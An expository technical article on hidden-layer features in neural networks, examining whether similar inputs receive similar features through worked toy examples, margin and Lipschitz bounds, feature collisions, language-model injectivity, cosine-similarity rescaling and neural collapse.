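# Hidden-layer features and the assumption that similar inputs get similar features

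## Features, the last hidden layer and the similarity assumption

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. People who work with networks usually describe the chain in two parts. The first and much larger part turns the input into a list of numbers, called the input's features, and the second applies a simple rule to those numbers to produce the output. This description is true almost by definition. A further assumption is that inputs that resemble one another get similar features, and that inputs with similar features resemble one another. Image search, checks for unfamiliar inputs, and explanations that point to similar training examples all rely on this assumption, which consists of several empirical claims that can be wrong.

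### From input to scores

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is $\max(0,x)$, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs on a large set of examples mostly match the right answers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

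*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes an image classifier later known as AlexNet. It takes in 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each). Its first hidden layer has 290,400 activations, its last has 4,096, and its output has 1,000 scores, one for each class of object.

The feature vector of an input, or its features for short, is the list of activations that the network computes for that input in a hidden layer. Any hidden layer could serve, but unless the text names another, "features" here means the last one, which also goes by the name of penultimate layer because only the output comes after it. The feature extractor is all of the network up to and including that layer. The head is the final linear step. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for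 Learned Representations*, treat this division as the standard convention. With $h$ for the features, the head computes

$$s = Wh + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class and one column per feature, $b$ holds one bias per class, and $s$ is the list of scores. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it isn't needed to find the highest-scoring class.

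Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, uses a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network has 64 features, so its $W$ holds 640 weights. The head receives only $h$, so two inputs with identical features get identical outputs, however different the inputs are.

Such pairs are easy to find. Yousefzadeh points out that the map from images to features is not one-to-one, and the pooling layers alone are enough to show this. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in a group, so it turns both (3, 0, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 3, 3) into 3. If nothing else carries the difference forward, no later layer can recover it.

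A language model ends in the same way. Its classes are the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its vocabulary, which number in the tens of thousands or more. Its features are the activations at the last position of the text so far, $W$ has one row for each token, and the softmax gives a probability for each possible next token.

### A network with two features

In a small example, the head has two features and two classes. Class A has weights (2, 0), class B has weights (0, 2), and there is no bias. An input with features (3, 1) gets the score $2\cdot3 + 0\cdot1 = 6$ for A and $0\cdot3 + 2\cdot1 = 2$ for B. The softmax gives A a probability of $e^6/(e^6+e^2) \approx 0.98$. An input with features (1, 3) gets the same probability for B. The head predicts A whenever the first feature is larger than the second, so the boundary between the classes is the diagonal line where the two features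 are equal. The example doesn't specify the layers underneath because the head works the same way whatever they are.

The two most common measures of how close two feature vectors are to each other are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, so from (3, 1) to (1, 3) it is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.83$. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths, which for the same pair gives $(3\cdot1+1\cdot3)/(\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{10}) = 0.6$. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

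Now add a third input with features (6, 2). The head assigns it to A with a probability above 0.999. Its cosine similarity to (3, 1) is exactly 1, but its Euclidean distance from (3, 1) is about 3.16. So by cosine the nearest neighbour of (3, 1) is the other A, and by Euclidean distance it is the B. "Close in feature space" has no meaning until somebody names the measure. (The disagreement disappears if one first rescales every vector to length one, because the squared distance is then $2 - 2\cos$, and both measures rank neighbours identically.)

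### How hidden layers became general-purpose descriptions

AlexNet became well known by winning the 2012 ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Near the end of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues took five test images and, for each, found the six training images whose 4,096 features were nearest by Euclidean distance. They wrote that when this distance is small, one can say that "the higher levels of the neural network consider them to be similar". The retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in a variety of poses, and the retrieved images were generally not close to the query image in their pixel values.

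The demonstration is striking, but it is weak evidence. It appears under qualitative evaluation in the paper, and the search covered only real photographs, so it could not have found an image that had nearby features but looked nothing like the query. The quoted phrase is an interpretation of distance that was not tested separately. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) still repeats it almost word for word and adds that neighbours in feature space share semantic content.

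Other groups soon began reusing such features. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network of AlexNet's design on ImageNet, froze its weights, and used its hidden activations to describe pictures from other collections. Features are called frozen when the extractor that produces them stays unchanged while someone trains a new head on them. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, Donahue and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these features with 30 examples per class. The best setting reached 86.9% accuracy, 2.6 points above a system that combined five kinds of hand-designed features. That setting used the layer before the last hidden one, and the last hidden layer generally scored one or two points lower. *DeCAF* won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award in 2024.

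Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested the idea on many more tasks. They took 4,096 activations from OverFeat, another ImageNet network (again from a layer before the last hidden one), scaled each vector to length one and trained linear classifiers on top. With some extra cropped and rotated training images, this reached 69.0% on indoor scenes, where the best system without such features had 64.0%. On 102 kinds of flowers it reached 86.8%, against 80.7% for a method that first cut the flower out of its background. They also tried retrieval, which means finding other pictures of the same building or scene. They ranked pictures by plain distance between features, after some standard rescaling, and beat comparably compact methods on every collection except one of sculptures.

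These results support the assumption less than they seem to. A linear classifier succeeds whenever a flat boundary can separate the classes, which implies little about which features are close together. The toy head separates (3, 1) and (6, 2) from (1, 3), yet the nearest neighbour of (3, 1) by Euclidean distance is (1, 3), which belongs to the other class. The retrieval experiments do provide evidence about distance, at least for ordinary photographs.

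The practice has grown since. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) presented Meta's image encoder (a feature extractor released for general use), which was trained without labels so that its features would work on many tasks without further adjustment. The team also used feature similarity to help choose the training data. They started with 1.2 billion web images, computed features for them with an earlier network, and typically retrieved the four web images with the highest cosine similarity to each picture in their larger curated collections. Judged by eye, the matches seemed good well beyond the fourth image. Training rewards the network for matching outputs on different crops of the same picture, while another loss term pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. The builders of such an encoder therefore chose part of its geometry, and it would be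 odd to count it as a discovery that two crops of one photograph get similar features.

Its successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), reports leading results in object detection and image segmentation from a single frozen encoder. *RootQuantV2* (2026) estimates the length of plant roots from underground photographs with DINOv3 fully frozen, and finds no gain from unfreezing its top layers. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a linear classifier on frozen features as a standard way to evaluate EEG foundation models. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for images of the retina, writes this classifier in the form given above, with features $z = f(x)$ and a score $w^\top z + b$.

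The other common test uses no trained head. It finds the $k$ nearest training examples in feature space and takes their most common label, as described in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). This applies the similarity assumption directly, so a high score is evidence that ordinary inputs with nearby features tend to share a label. Implementations differ in how they measure nearness and weight the votes. *geo-eval-harness* (2026), which tests models of satellite and map data, takes the five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance and weights them equally. *Masked Swingers* (2026) standardises every feature first and then weights each vote by $\exp(s/T)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity. At $T = 0.05$, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with 0.8. *Masked Swingers* chooses $k$ and $T$ by searching on the same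 data that produces the final score, so that score is something of a best case for how well nearness predicts labels.

### The assumption, stated and taken apart

Most work of this kind leaves the assumption unstated, but *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) states it as Assumption 1. The paper aims to detect inputs of a kind absent from a classifier's training data. It assumes that the layers near the output carry high-level information and that the activations there are "similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes".

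Their method records, for each class, the lowest and highest value that each neuron takes on the training examples. These ranges define a box in feature space. In their two-neuron illustration, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigns a new input to that class, activations of (0.02, 0.35) pass, and activations of (0.20, 0.35) raise a warning.

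Assumption 1 makes two separate promises. Same class, similar features is one. Different class, different features is the other, and it amounts to saying that similar features imply the same class. Henzinger and colleagues hedge on both. They split each class into clusters with a box apiece, because the features of one class often occupy several separate regions. (Late in training, the features of a class can instead shrink towards a single point, a pattern known as neural collapse.) They also concede that a point inside a box need not belong to the class, and suggest running a second detector alongside. Neither half says anything about what the head does with the features, which makes a third thing to check. The full assumption comes apart like this:

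- The *input-to-feature claim*: inputs that are alike get features that are close.
- The *feature-to-input claim*: inputs whose features are close are themselves alike.
- The *feature-to-decision claim*: inputs whose features are close get the same decision.

"Alike" can also mean two things: close in raw values, such as pixel by pixel, or alike to people. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one stripe's width changes many pixels from dark to light or back, but anyone would call it the same picture. Changing the 1 in a price tag of 10.00 to a 7 alters hardly any pixels, but it changes the price. AlexNet's elephants were alike to people but far apart in raw values. Experimenters rarely ask people directly whether inputs are alike. They mostly rely on a shared class label, which is a coarse substitute because two images labeled "dog" may have little else in common.

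We can see that the three claims are separate by using the toy head to sort tomatoes. The first feature measures redness, the second measures greenness, class A is "ripe" and class B is "unripe".

A ripe tomato under the usual lamp has features (3, 1). Someone installs a lamp three times as bright, and the same tomato now comes out at (9, 3). To a shopper nothing has changed, but the Euclidean distance between the two vectors is about 6.3, more than twice the distance from (3, 1) to an unripe tomato at (1, 3). The input-to-feature claim has failed. The other two can stand, since the neighbours of each point are still ripe tomatoes and the head calls them all ripe. (Cosine similarity would miss this failure altogether, because both vectors point the same way.)

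Next, with the old lamp back, a red sock falls onto the belt and also has features (3, 1). Photographs of the sock are close to each other in feature space, and so are photographs of the tomato, so the input-to-feature claim holds. The feature-to-input claim fails, because a sock and a tomato are not very similar in either sense of the word. Since their features are the same, both get the label "ripe". This is wrong for the sock but consistent with the feature-to-decision claim, which is only about whether decisions are equal, not whether they are correct. An attacker who can create such matches on purpose can use them to plant misleading examples in training data, which is called poisoning.

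The last failure can occur with two half-ripe tomatoes that nobody could tell apart, whose features are (2.05, 2.00) and (2.00, 2.05), a distance of 0.07. The head classifies the first as ripe, with a probability of about 0.52, and the second as unripe. The decisions differ even though the inputs and features are similar. Better training cannot remove every such case, because any head that gives both answers has a boundary between them. The feature-to-decision claim is safe only when the distance between two feature vectors is smaller than the distance from one of them to the boundary, which is called its feature margin.

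## What mathematics guarantees about distances between features

The feature-to-decision claim has the firmest mathematical support of the three. The head is a single linear step, so its decision boundaries are flat, and anyone with the weights can compute the distance from an input's features to the nearest boundary.

### The margin around a decision

Suppose the head gives class $i$ the highest score for features $h$, and let $j$ be some other class. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their rows of $W$, the gap between the two scores is

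$$s_i - s_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h + b_i - b_j.$$

Moving the features by a step $\delta$ changes the gap by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\delta$. A step of a given length closes the gap fastest when it points directly against $w_i - w_j$, and it then closes the gap by its own length times the length of $w_i - w_j$. So the shortest step that reaches the boundary between $i$ and $j$ has length

$$m_{ij} = \frac{s_i - s_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert},$$

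and the feature margin is the smallest of these values over all the other classes.

In the toy network, the features (3, 1) get scores of 6 and 2, a gap of 4. The weight difference is (2, 0) − (0, 2) = (2, −2), which has length $\sqrt8$, so the margin is $4/\sqrt8 = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. This matches the distance to the nearest boundary point, (2, 2), so every feature vector within 1.41 of (3, 1) gets the label "ripe". For the half-ripe tomato at (2.05, 2.00), the gap is 0.1 and the margin is about 0.035, which is why its near-twin at a distance of 0.07 could get the other label.

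Yousefzadeh sets up the same calculation as an optimisation problem with one extra restriction. Features produced by the function $\max(0,x)$, known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), can't be negative, so boundary points with negative coordinates are excluded. This restriction can't shorten the distance to the boundary, so the simple formula never overestimates it.

The margin depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by ten and dividing $W$ by ten leaves every output the same but makes the margin ten times as large. A margin of 1.41 is therefore informative only when compared with other distances in the same network, such as the 2.83 between (3, 1) and (1, 3).

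A related bound covers the scores themselves. For any two feature vectors,

$$\lVert s(h) - s(h')\rVert \le \sigma_{\max}(W)\,\lVert h - h'\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, the largest singular value of $W$, is the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The toy head doubles everything, so its value is 2. Going from (3, 1) to (1, 3) moves the scores from (6, 2) to (2, 6), a distance of 5.66, which is exactly twice 2.83. The softmax then shrinks differences further. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that it at least halves them (earlier literature had only that it doesn't enlarge them). Small differences in features therefore produce limited differences in probabilities, and the limit is often tight enough to be useful because it involves only one layer.

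### Bounds through the whole network

The input-to-feature claim needs a similar bound for the feature extractor, which has many layers. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ if

$$\lVert f(u) - f(v)\rVert \le K\,\lVert u - v\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, and ReLU has a constant of 1. When one function feeds into another, the constants multiply, because the second can stretch whatever the first has already stretched. For a plain stack of layers this gives

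$$K \le \sigma_{\max}(W_1)\,\sigma_{\max}(W_2)\cdots\sigma_{\max}(W_L).$$

Ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2, allow distances to grow by a factor of up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the toy head were attached to such an extractor, the margin of 1.41 would guarantee an unchanged label only for input changes smaller than about 0.0014.

The true factor can be far smaller than the product of the layers' constants. Suppose that one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they return positive inputs unchanged. Five such pairs have a bound of 1,024 and never stretch anything. The bound is tight only when every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019)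 gives this as one of two reasons why the product is a bad estimate. The other is that the product covers every possible input, while a network receives only a small part of that space. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product arguably the most widely used bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be overly conservative.

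The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a conservative upper bound on the network's constant. The exact constant is NP-hard to compute, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared this upper bound with a lower bound. They got the lower bound by measuring how steeply the output changes around each of many training examples and taking the largest value. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound.

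They also trained a classifier on points in a plane, where they could check the answer by sampling a million locations. The floor was 135.8, the ceiling 389.1, and the steepest slope in the sample 144.2. For ResNet18, a smaller image classifier, they looked for steeper places by blending the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the floor is the better guide to what networks do around realistic inputs. It isn't a guarantee, since a steeper place may lie somewhere that nobody sampled. (The measurements also include the head, so they bear on the extractor only indirectly.)

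They also found that training made the networks much steeper. In a small network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, the lower bound on steepness rose 63-fold. In the two-dimensional example, the slope was greatest along the boundaries between classes, where a classifier has to change its output over a short distance. So the network learns some sensitivity to small changes.

A bound of 1,024 means that distances can grow by at most a factor of 1,024, but they may grow far less. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives an example from transformers, the design behind most language models. Its method keeps a transformer's Lipschitz constant under a chosen bound during training, but the bound still rises rapidly with depth unless every layer's weights have unit norm. Despite high bounds, the largest activations in these models were between 50 and 110, compared with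 148,000 in an ordinary transformer. The usual form of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions, has no global bound because it multiplies parts of the input by one another. Khromov and Singh could therefore report only a lower bound on the constant for standard vision transformers.

Even a tight bound would support the input-to-feature claim only for inputs that are close in raw values. An extractor with a constant of 1 could still give very different features to the striped-shirt photograph and its shifted copy, because their pixel values differ so much. Theorems of this kind don't cover two inputs just because people see them as alike, since they measure similarity only by distance between raw values.

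### Inputs with identical features

A Lipschitz bound limits how far apart the features of two inputs can be, but not how close together. An extractor that gives every input the same features is as smooth as possible, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, yet it completely violates the claim that similar features imply similar inputs.

Real extractors lose information less drastically. Max pooling is one way, and ReLU is another: two inputs that reach it as (2, −1) and (2, −7) both come out as (2, 0). Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, worked out how many inputs coincide in this way. They take a layer that receives $d$ numbers, and a target input for which $N_+$ of the layer's neurons have positive sums. Another input gives the same activations if it meets two conditions:

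- Each of the $N_+$ active neurons has exactly the same sum as for the target.
- Every other neuron has a sum of zero or less.

Each equality removes at most one dimension, so if $N_+$ is smaller than $d$, at least $d - N_+$ dimensions remain. Each inequality then cuts away one side of that space, except in a special case where the inequalities cut nothing away and the whole subspace remains. The result is a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that may extend to infinity, so any mixture of two colliding points also collides.

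One test network classifies handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so its first hidden layer receives 784 numbers and has 256 neurons. At most 256 neurons can be active, so there are at least 528 dimensions in which the input can change without affecting the active neurons' sums. If the inactive neurons' sums are strictly below zero, the input can move some distance in any of those directions without changing any activation. Training on more data would change the size and shape of the region where activations stay the same, but it generally wouldn't remove the region, which comes from the activation function.

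A point in the proposition's polytope may have pixel values outside the range of a real image. For later layers, the polytope lies in the space of the previous layer's activations, and there may be no input that produces a given point in it. Li and colleagues therefore searched for colliding images by optimisation, and the collisions they found were approximate.

With 256 levels for each of AlexNet's 150,528 input values, there are $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images. Its 4,096 features, stored at 32 bits each, can take at most $2^{131{,}072}$ combinations, so most images must have exactly the same features as a vast number of others. But nearly all possible images look like static, so the count doesn't establish that a recognisable image of a dog ever has the same features as a recognisable image of a teapot.

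### Distinct prompts and almost identical features

For language models there is a theorem that seems to point the other way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer language model almost surely gives different features to any two different prompts. ("Injective" is the mathematical word for one-to-one, and "features" here means the final activations at the last position of the text.)

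The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their features as a function of the network's weights. Every component of the network has to be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve in a plane, which a random point hits with probability zero. So the proof needs only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different features, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. Randomly chosen starting weights then separate the two prompts with probability one. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so the conclusion extends to all pairs. The result still holds after training, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't concentrate the distribution of possible weights on a set of measure zero in a finite number of steps.

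This is consistent with the result on polytopes, because the theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so isn't real-analytic. Many language models use smooth alternatives to ReLU. The inputs also differ, since prompts form a finite list and the polytopes exist in a continuous space. Nikolaou and colleagues also name ways to force a collision deliberately, such as giving two tokens the same starting vector.

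They tested six models on 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions, defined as distances below one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest features, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance among the 100,000 prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. The minimum of 0.620 rules out a collision in the sample, but we can't tell from it whether the closest prompts resemble each other, or whether 0.620 is large for that model.

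The theorem also treats features as real numbers with unlimited digits. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 32 bits per feature, there are more possible 8,000-token prompts than possible feature vectors, and the model accepts much longer prompts. On a real computer, some different prompts must therefore have identical features, although a random search would be very unlikely to find them.

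Features that are never identical can still be very close. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the features of two sequences that differ only by a repetition of the last token get closer as the sequences grow longer. Eventually the difference is too small for the computer's number format to represent. In exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, so both theorems can be true of the same model. Features can also nearly coincide for sequences of ordinary length. *TIDE* (2026) uses a LLaMa-type model with a billion parameters to compare sentences that differ in a single token, for selected pairs of tokens. For these pairs, the average distance between features stays small through most of the network and grows only in the last few layers.

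If the features of the red sock from the tomato belt were (3.000001, 1) instead of (3, 1), they would no longer be identical to the tomato's. But a search for the tomato's nearest neighbours would still return the sock, and the head would still classify it as ripe.

Injectivity does establish that the information about the prompt is still present somewhere in the features' digits. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that recovery therefore has a single correct answer, but someone still has to compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues do this for GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting features match. Their method recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, without an error. However, it uses the features at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work. Most applications need to judge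 a prompt's meaning by distance, which is different from reconstructing the prompt from its features.

### Whether the similarity values mean anything

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that in some models the distances between features are partly an accident of training. They study recommendation models, which represent each user and each product by a vector and predict the user's interest in a product by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A user's vector corresponds to $h$ in the notation used here, and a product's vector to a row of $W$.

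The difficulty is that one can multiply any feature by a constant and divide the matching column of $W$ by the same constant. The scores don't change, but the cosine similarities do. In the toy network, take a query tomato at (3, 1), a ripe one at (2, 0) and an unripe one at (1, 3). Now multiply the second feature by ten and divide its weight by ten:

| Compared with the query | Cosine before | Cosine after | Scores before and after |
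|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomato | 0.95 | 0.29 | 4 and 0 |
| Unripe tomato | 0.60 | 0.97 | 2 and 6 |

The nearest neighbour has switched from the ripe tomato to the unripe one, in a network that makes exactly the same predictions as before.

Whether training selects one of the rescaled versions depends on the penalty it uses to discourage large weights. Steck and colleagues analyse linear models under two common penalties. One applies only to the product of the two weight matrices, so it is the same for all the rescaled versions. In an extreme case, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. The other penalty applies to each matrix separately, much as weight decay does in deep networks, and it determines the cosines uniquely. Whether these values are the most meaningful ones remains an open question.

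In simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 products in five known groups, different rescalings also produced very different patterns of similarity. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they didn't test any. One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity, so that training shapes the similarities measured later.

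Later evidence suggests that the choice of scale matters in practice, though perhaps less than the extreme case implies. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tests whether text-embedding models (feature extractors for text) rank expressions of measurement sensibly by similarity. Cosine similarity gives every feature the same weight, so the paper also fits a linear model that can weight them differently. Reweighting raised the average score across all models from 33.4 to 36.4, where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking, and raised the score for e5_large_v2 from 35.7 to 48.1. The features therefore contained some of the missing information, but reweighting recovered only a small part of the shortfall.

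Rescaling is the mildest of the available freedoms. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every way in which a two-layer linear network can solve a task perfectly. If the first layer has weights $W_1$ and the second $W_2$, then for any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1.$$

The first layer can therefore rotate, stretch and skew its features while the second layer undoes the change. For many solutions, the arrangement of the features is almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues choose a solution in which the training items' features, plotted as points, outline an elephant.

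They then tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights so that the features of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Other changes leave the output exactly the same for every possible input. The simplest is to add a hidden neuron whose activation the head multiplies by zero. If the toy network gained such a neuron as a third feature, for stem length, two ripe tomatoes could have features (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50), which are 50 apart, and still get the same scores.

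High accuracy doesn't imply that feature distances follow the task. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to random changes in the weights does make them follow it. In linear networks, this robustness selects solutions in which the training data completely determine the similarity between any two inputs. Good performance on new data and robustness to random changes in the input aren't enough, because solutions with arbitrary arrangements of features can have both. The digit networks behaved similarly. Versions with added or rescaled neurons lost accuracy sooner when the weights were noisy.

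### Generalising and telling apart

Giving similar inputs similar features also has a drawback. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derive it for a simple task in which a model stores two items and must identify which one is closer to a third, the probe. The model treats anything within a certain range of the probe as fully similar to it and anything beyond that range as not similar at all. Let $b$ be the share of all items that fall within range of a typical probe.

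In the generalisation test the probe is a new item. The model answers correctly when exactly one of the stored items is within range, which happens with probability $2b(1-b)$, and otherwise it guesses. In the identification test the probe is one of the stored items. That item is always within range of itself, so the model has to guess only if the other one is too, which happens with probability $b$. If the range covers the same share of the space everywhere, the chances of success are

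$$p_{\text{general}} = \tfrac12 + b - b^2, \qquad p_{\text{identify}} = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the model identifies items 95% of the time and generalises correctly 59% of the time. With $b = 0.5$, both figures are 75%, and both fall as $b$ increases further. Identification gets much harder with more items in memory. With ten items and $b = 0.5$, the model picks the right one only about 20% of the time.

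The trade-off depends on the limited range. If similarity fell exponentially with distance and the model could compute it with perfect precision, a steep enough decline would make both tests nearly perfect. For the same reason, the result is compatible with exact recovery of prompts, which relies on differences far too small for a coarse measure of similarity to detect.

Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network on the task, and its similarity function declined gradually instead of dropping at a threshold. The formulas above matched it only roughly. A version they derived for gradual decline fitted well, but they chose it after seeing the network's behaviour. They also trained a ResNet-50 on bird photographs and varied the weight on two goals, judging which species are close evolutionary relatives and telling species apart. More weight on relatedness improved those judgments and made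 identification worse, as the theory predicts. They tested language models only on judging which of two birth years was closer to a third. Accuracy fell for distant years, which supports the assumption of limited range but doesn't test the trade-off. The theory also doesn't cover representations that combine simpler parts, as sentences do.

The results in this area differ in how far they apply to real networks. The margin formula and the product bound hold for any network of the right form, and one can evaluate them using a trained network's actual weights. The linear models of Steck and of Braun serve mainly as counterexamples. A single network with perfect predictions and meaningless distances, however simple, shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee meaningful distances. It doesn't show how often training produces such a network, and Braun and colleagues leave aside how training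 arrives at any particular solution. There is reason to expect training to favour orderly solutions, since weight decay penalises large weights and gradient descent seems to have a similar effect even without it. The digit network that Braun and colleagues trained from small starting weights also had features that followed the task until the researchers rearranged them.

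## How trained networks arrange the features of ordinary inputs

Many arrangements of the features can give the same predictions, so we have to measure which one training produces. Measurements of image classifiers show a pattern called neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training and the classes spread out evenly.

### The four properties of neural collapse

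In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three kinds of network and seven collections of images. They kept training long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images, a period they call the terminal phase. In practice, they count it from the first epoch (one full pass through the training data) with 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because wrong labels in some collections can prevent a perfect score.

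Let $C$ be the number of classes, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of the training examples in class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average over all classes. Write $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ for a class mean measured from the overall centre. As training continues, four things happen together:

1. The features of each class gather at their class mean, so $h - \mu_c \to 0$ for every training example in class $c$.
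2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, with $\cos(m_c, m_{c'}) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ for every pair of classes.
3. Each row of the head's weight matrix lines up with the mean of its class, so $w_c$ becomes proportional to $m_c$, with the same factor for every class.
4. The head's decision becomes the same as picking the nearest class mean: $\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c\rVert$.

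A common measure of the first property is the average squared distance between the examples and their own class mean, divided by the average squared distance between the class means and the centre. Full collapse makes this ratio zero.

The cosine in the second property is the lowest that $C$ equally spaced directions can have. The vectors $m_c$ add up to zero because they are measured from their own average. If each has length one and every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\cos$, and setting this to zero gives a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$.

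With three classes the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. Suppose a tomato sorter has the classes ripe, half-ripe and unripe. After collapse, and measured from the centre, the three class means could lie at

$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

the corners of a triangle with sides of about 1.73. The rows of $W$ point at the same corners. A ripe tomato gets scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so its feature margin is $1.5/\sqrt3 \approx 0.87$, exactly half the distance to either of the other corners. That is as much room as a decision can have in this arrangement. But the half-ripe tomatoes are now no closer to the ripe ones than the unripe tomatoes are, and the natural order of the three classes has vanished from the distances. (With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 it is barely more than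 90.)

Much of this happens in the terminal phase of training, after the classifier has learned the training labels. Test accuracy also rose during this phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and image dataset, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, where one network's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

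### How far collapse goes in practice

Later work suggests treating collapse as a tendency and measuring how far it has gone. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training rarely reaches full collapse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. When weight decay applies only to the head, training can shrink $W$ and enlarge the features by the same factor. This reduces the penalty without changing the scores, so the loss can keep falling even if the angles don't improve. Koromilas and colleagues prevent this by scaling all features and all rows of $W$ to length one. When they also use two new loss functions, their networks reach at least 95% on measures of collapse.

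Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, also finds that collapse is slow under cross-entropy. In her setup, a network classified every training image correctly from the tenth epoch, but its ratio of within-class to between-class variation was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. Her usual threshold for collapse is 0.01. To reach it, she switches to squared error, which penalises the squared difference between each class's score and its target, which is one for the right class and zero for the rest.

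Rupa also tested whether training determines the scale of the features. She multiplied the features of partly trained networks by 0.3 or by 3, then resumed training with squared error and weight decay. In both cases, the features' average length returned to the same value. So training can fix the scale of the features, even though in principle they could be rescaled freely. That value varied a great deal with the network and the images, and the experiments used only small networks and small images.

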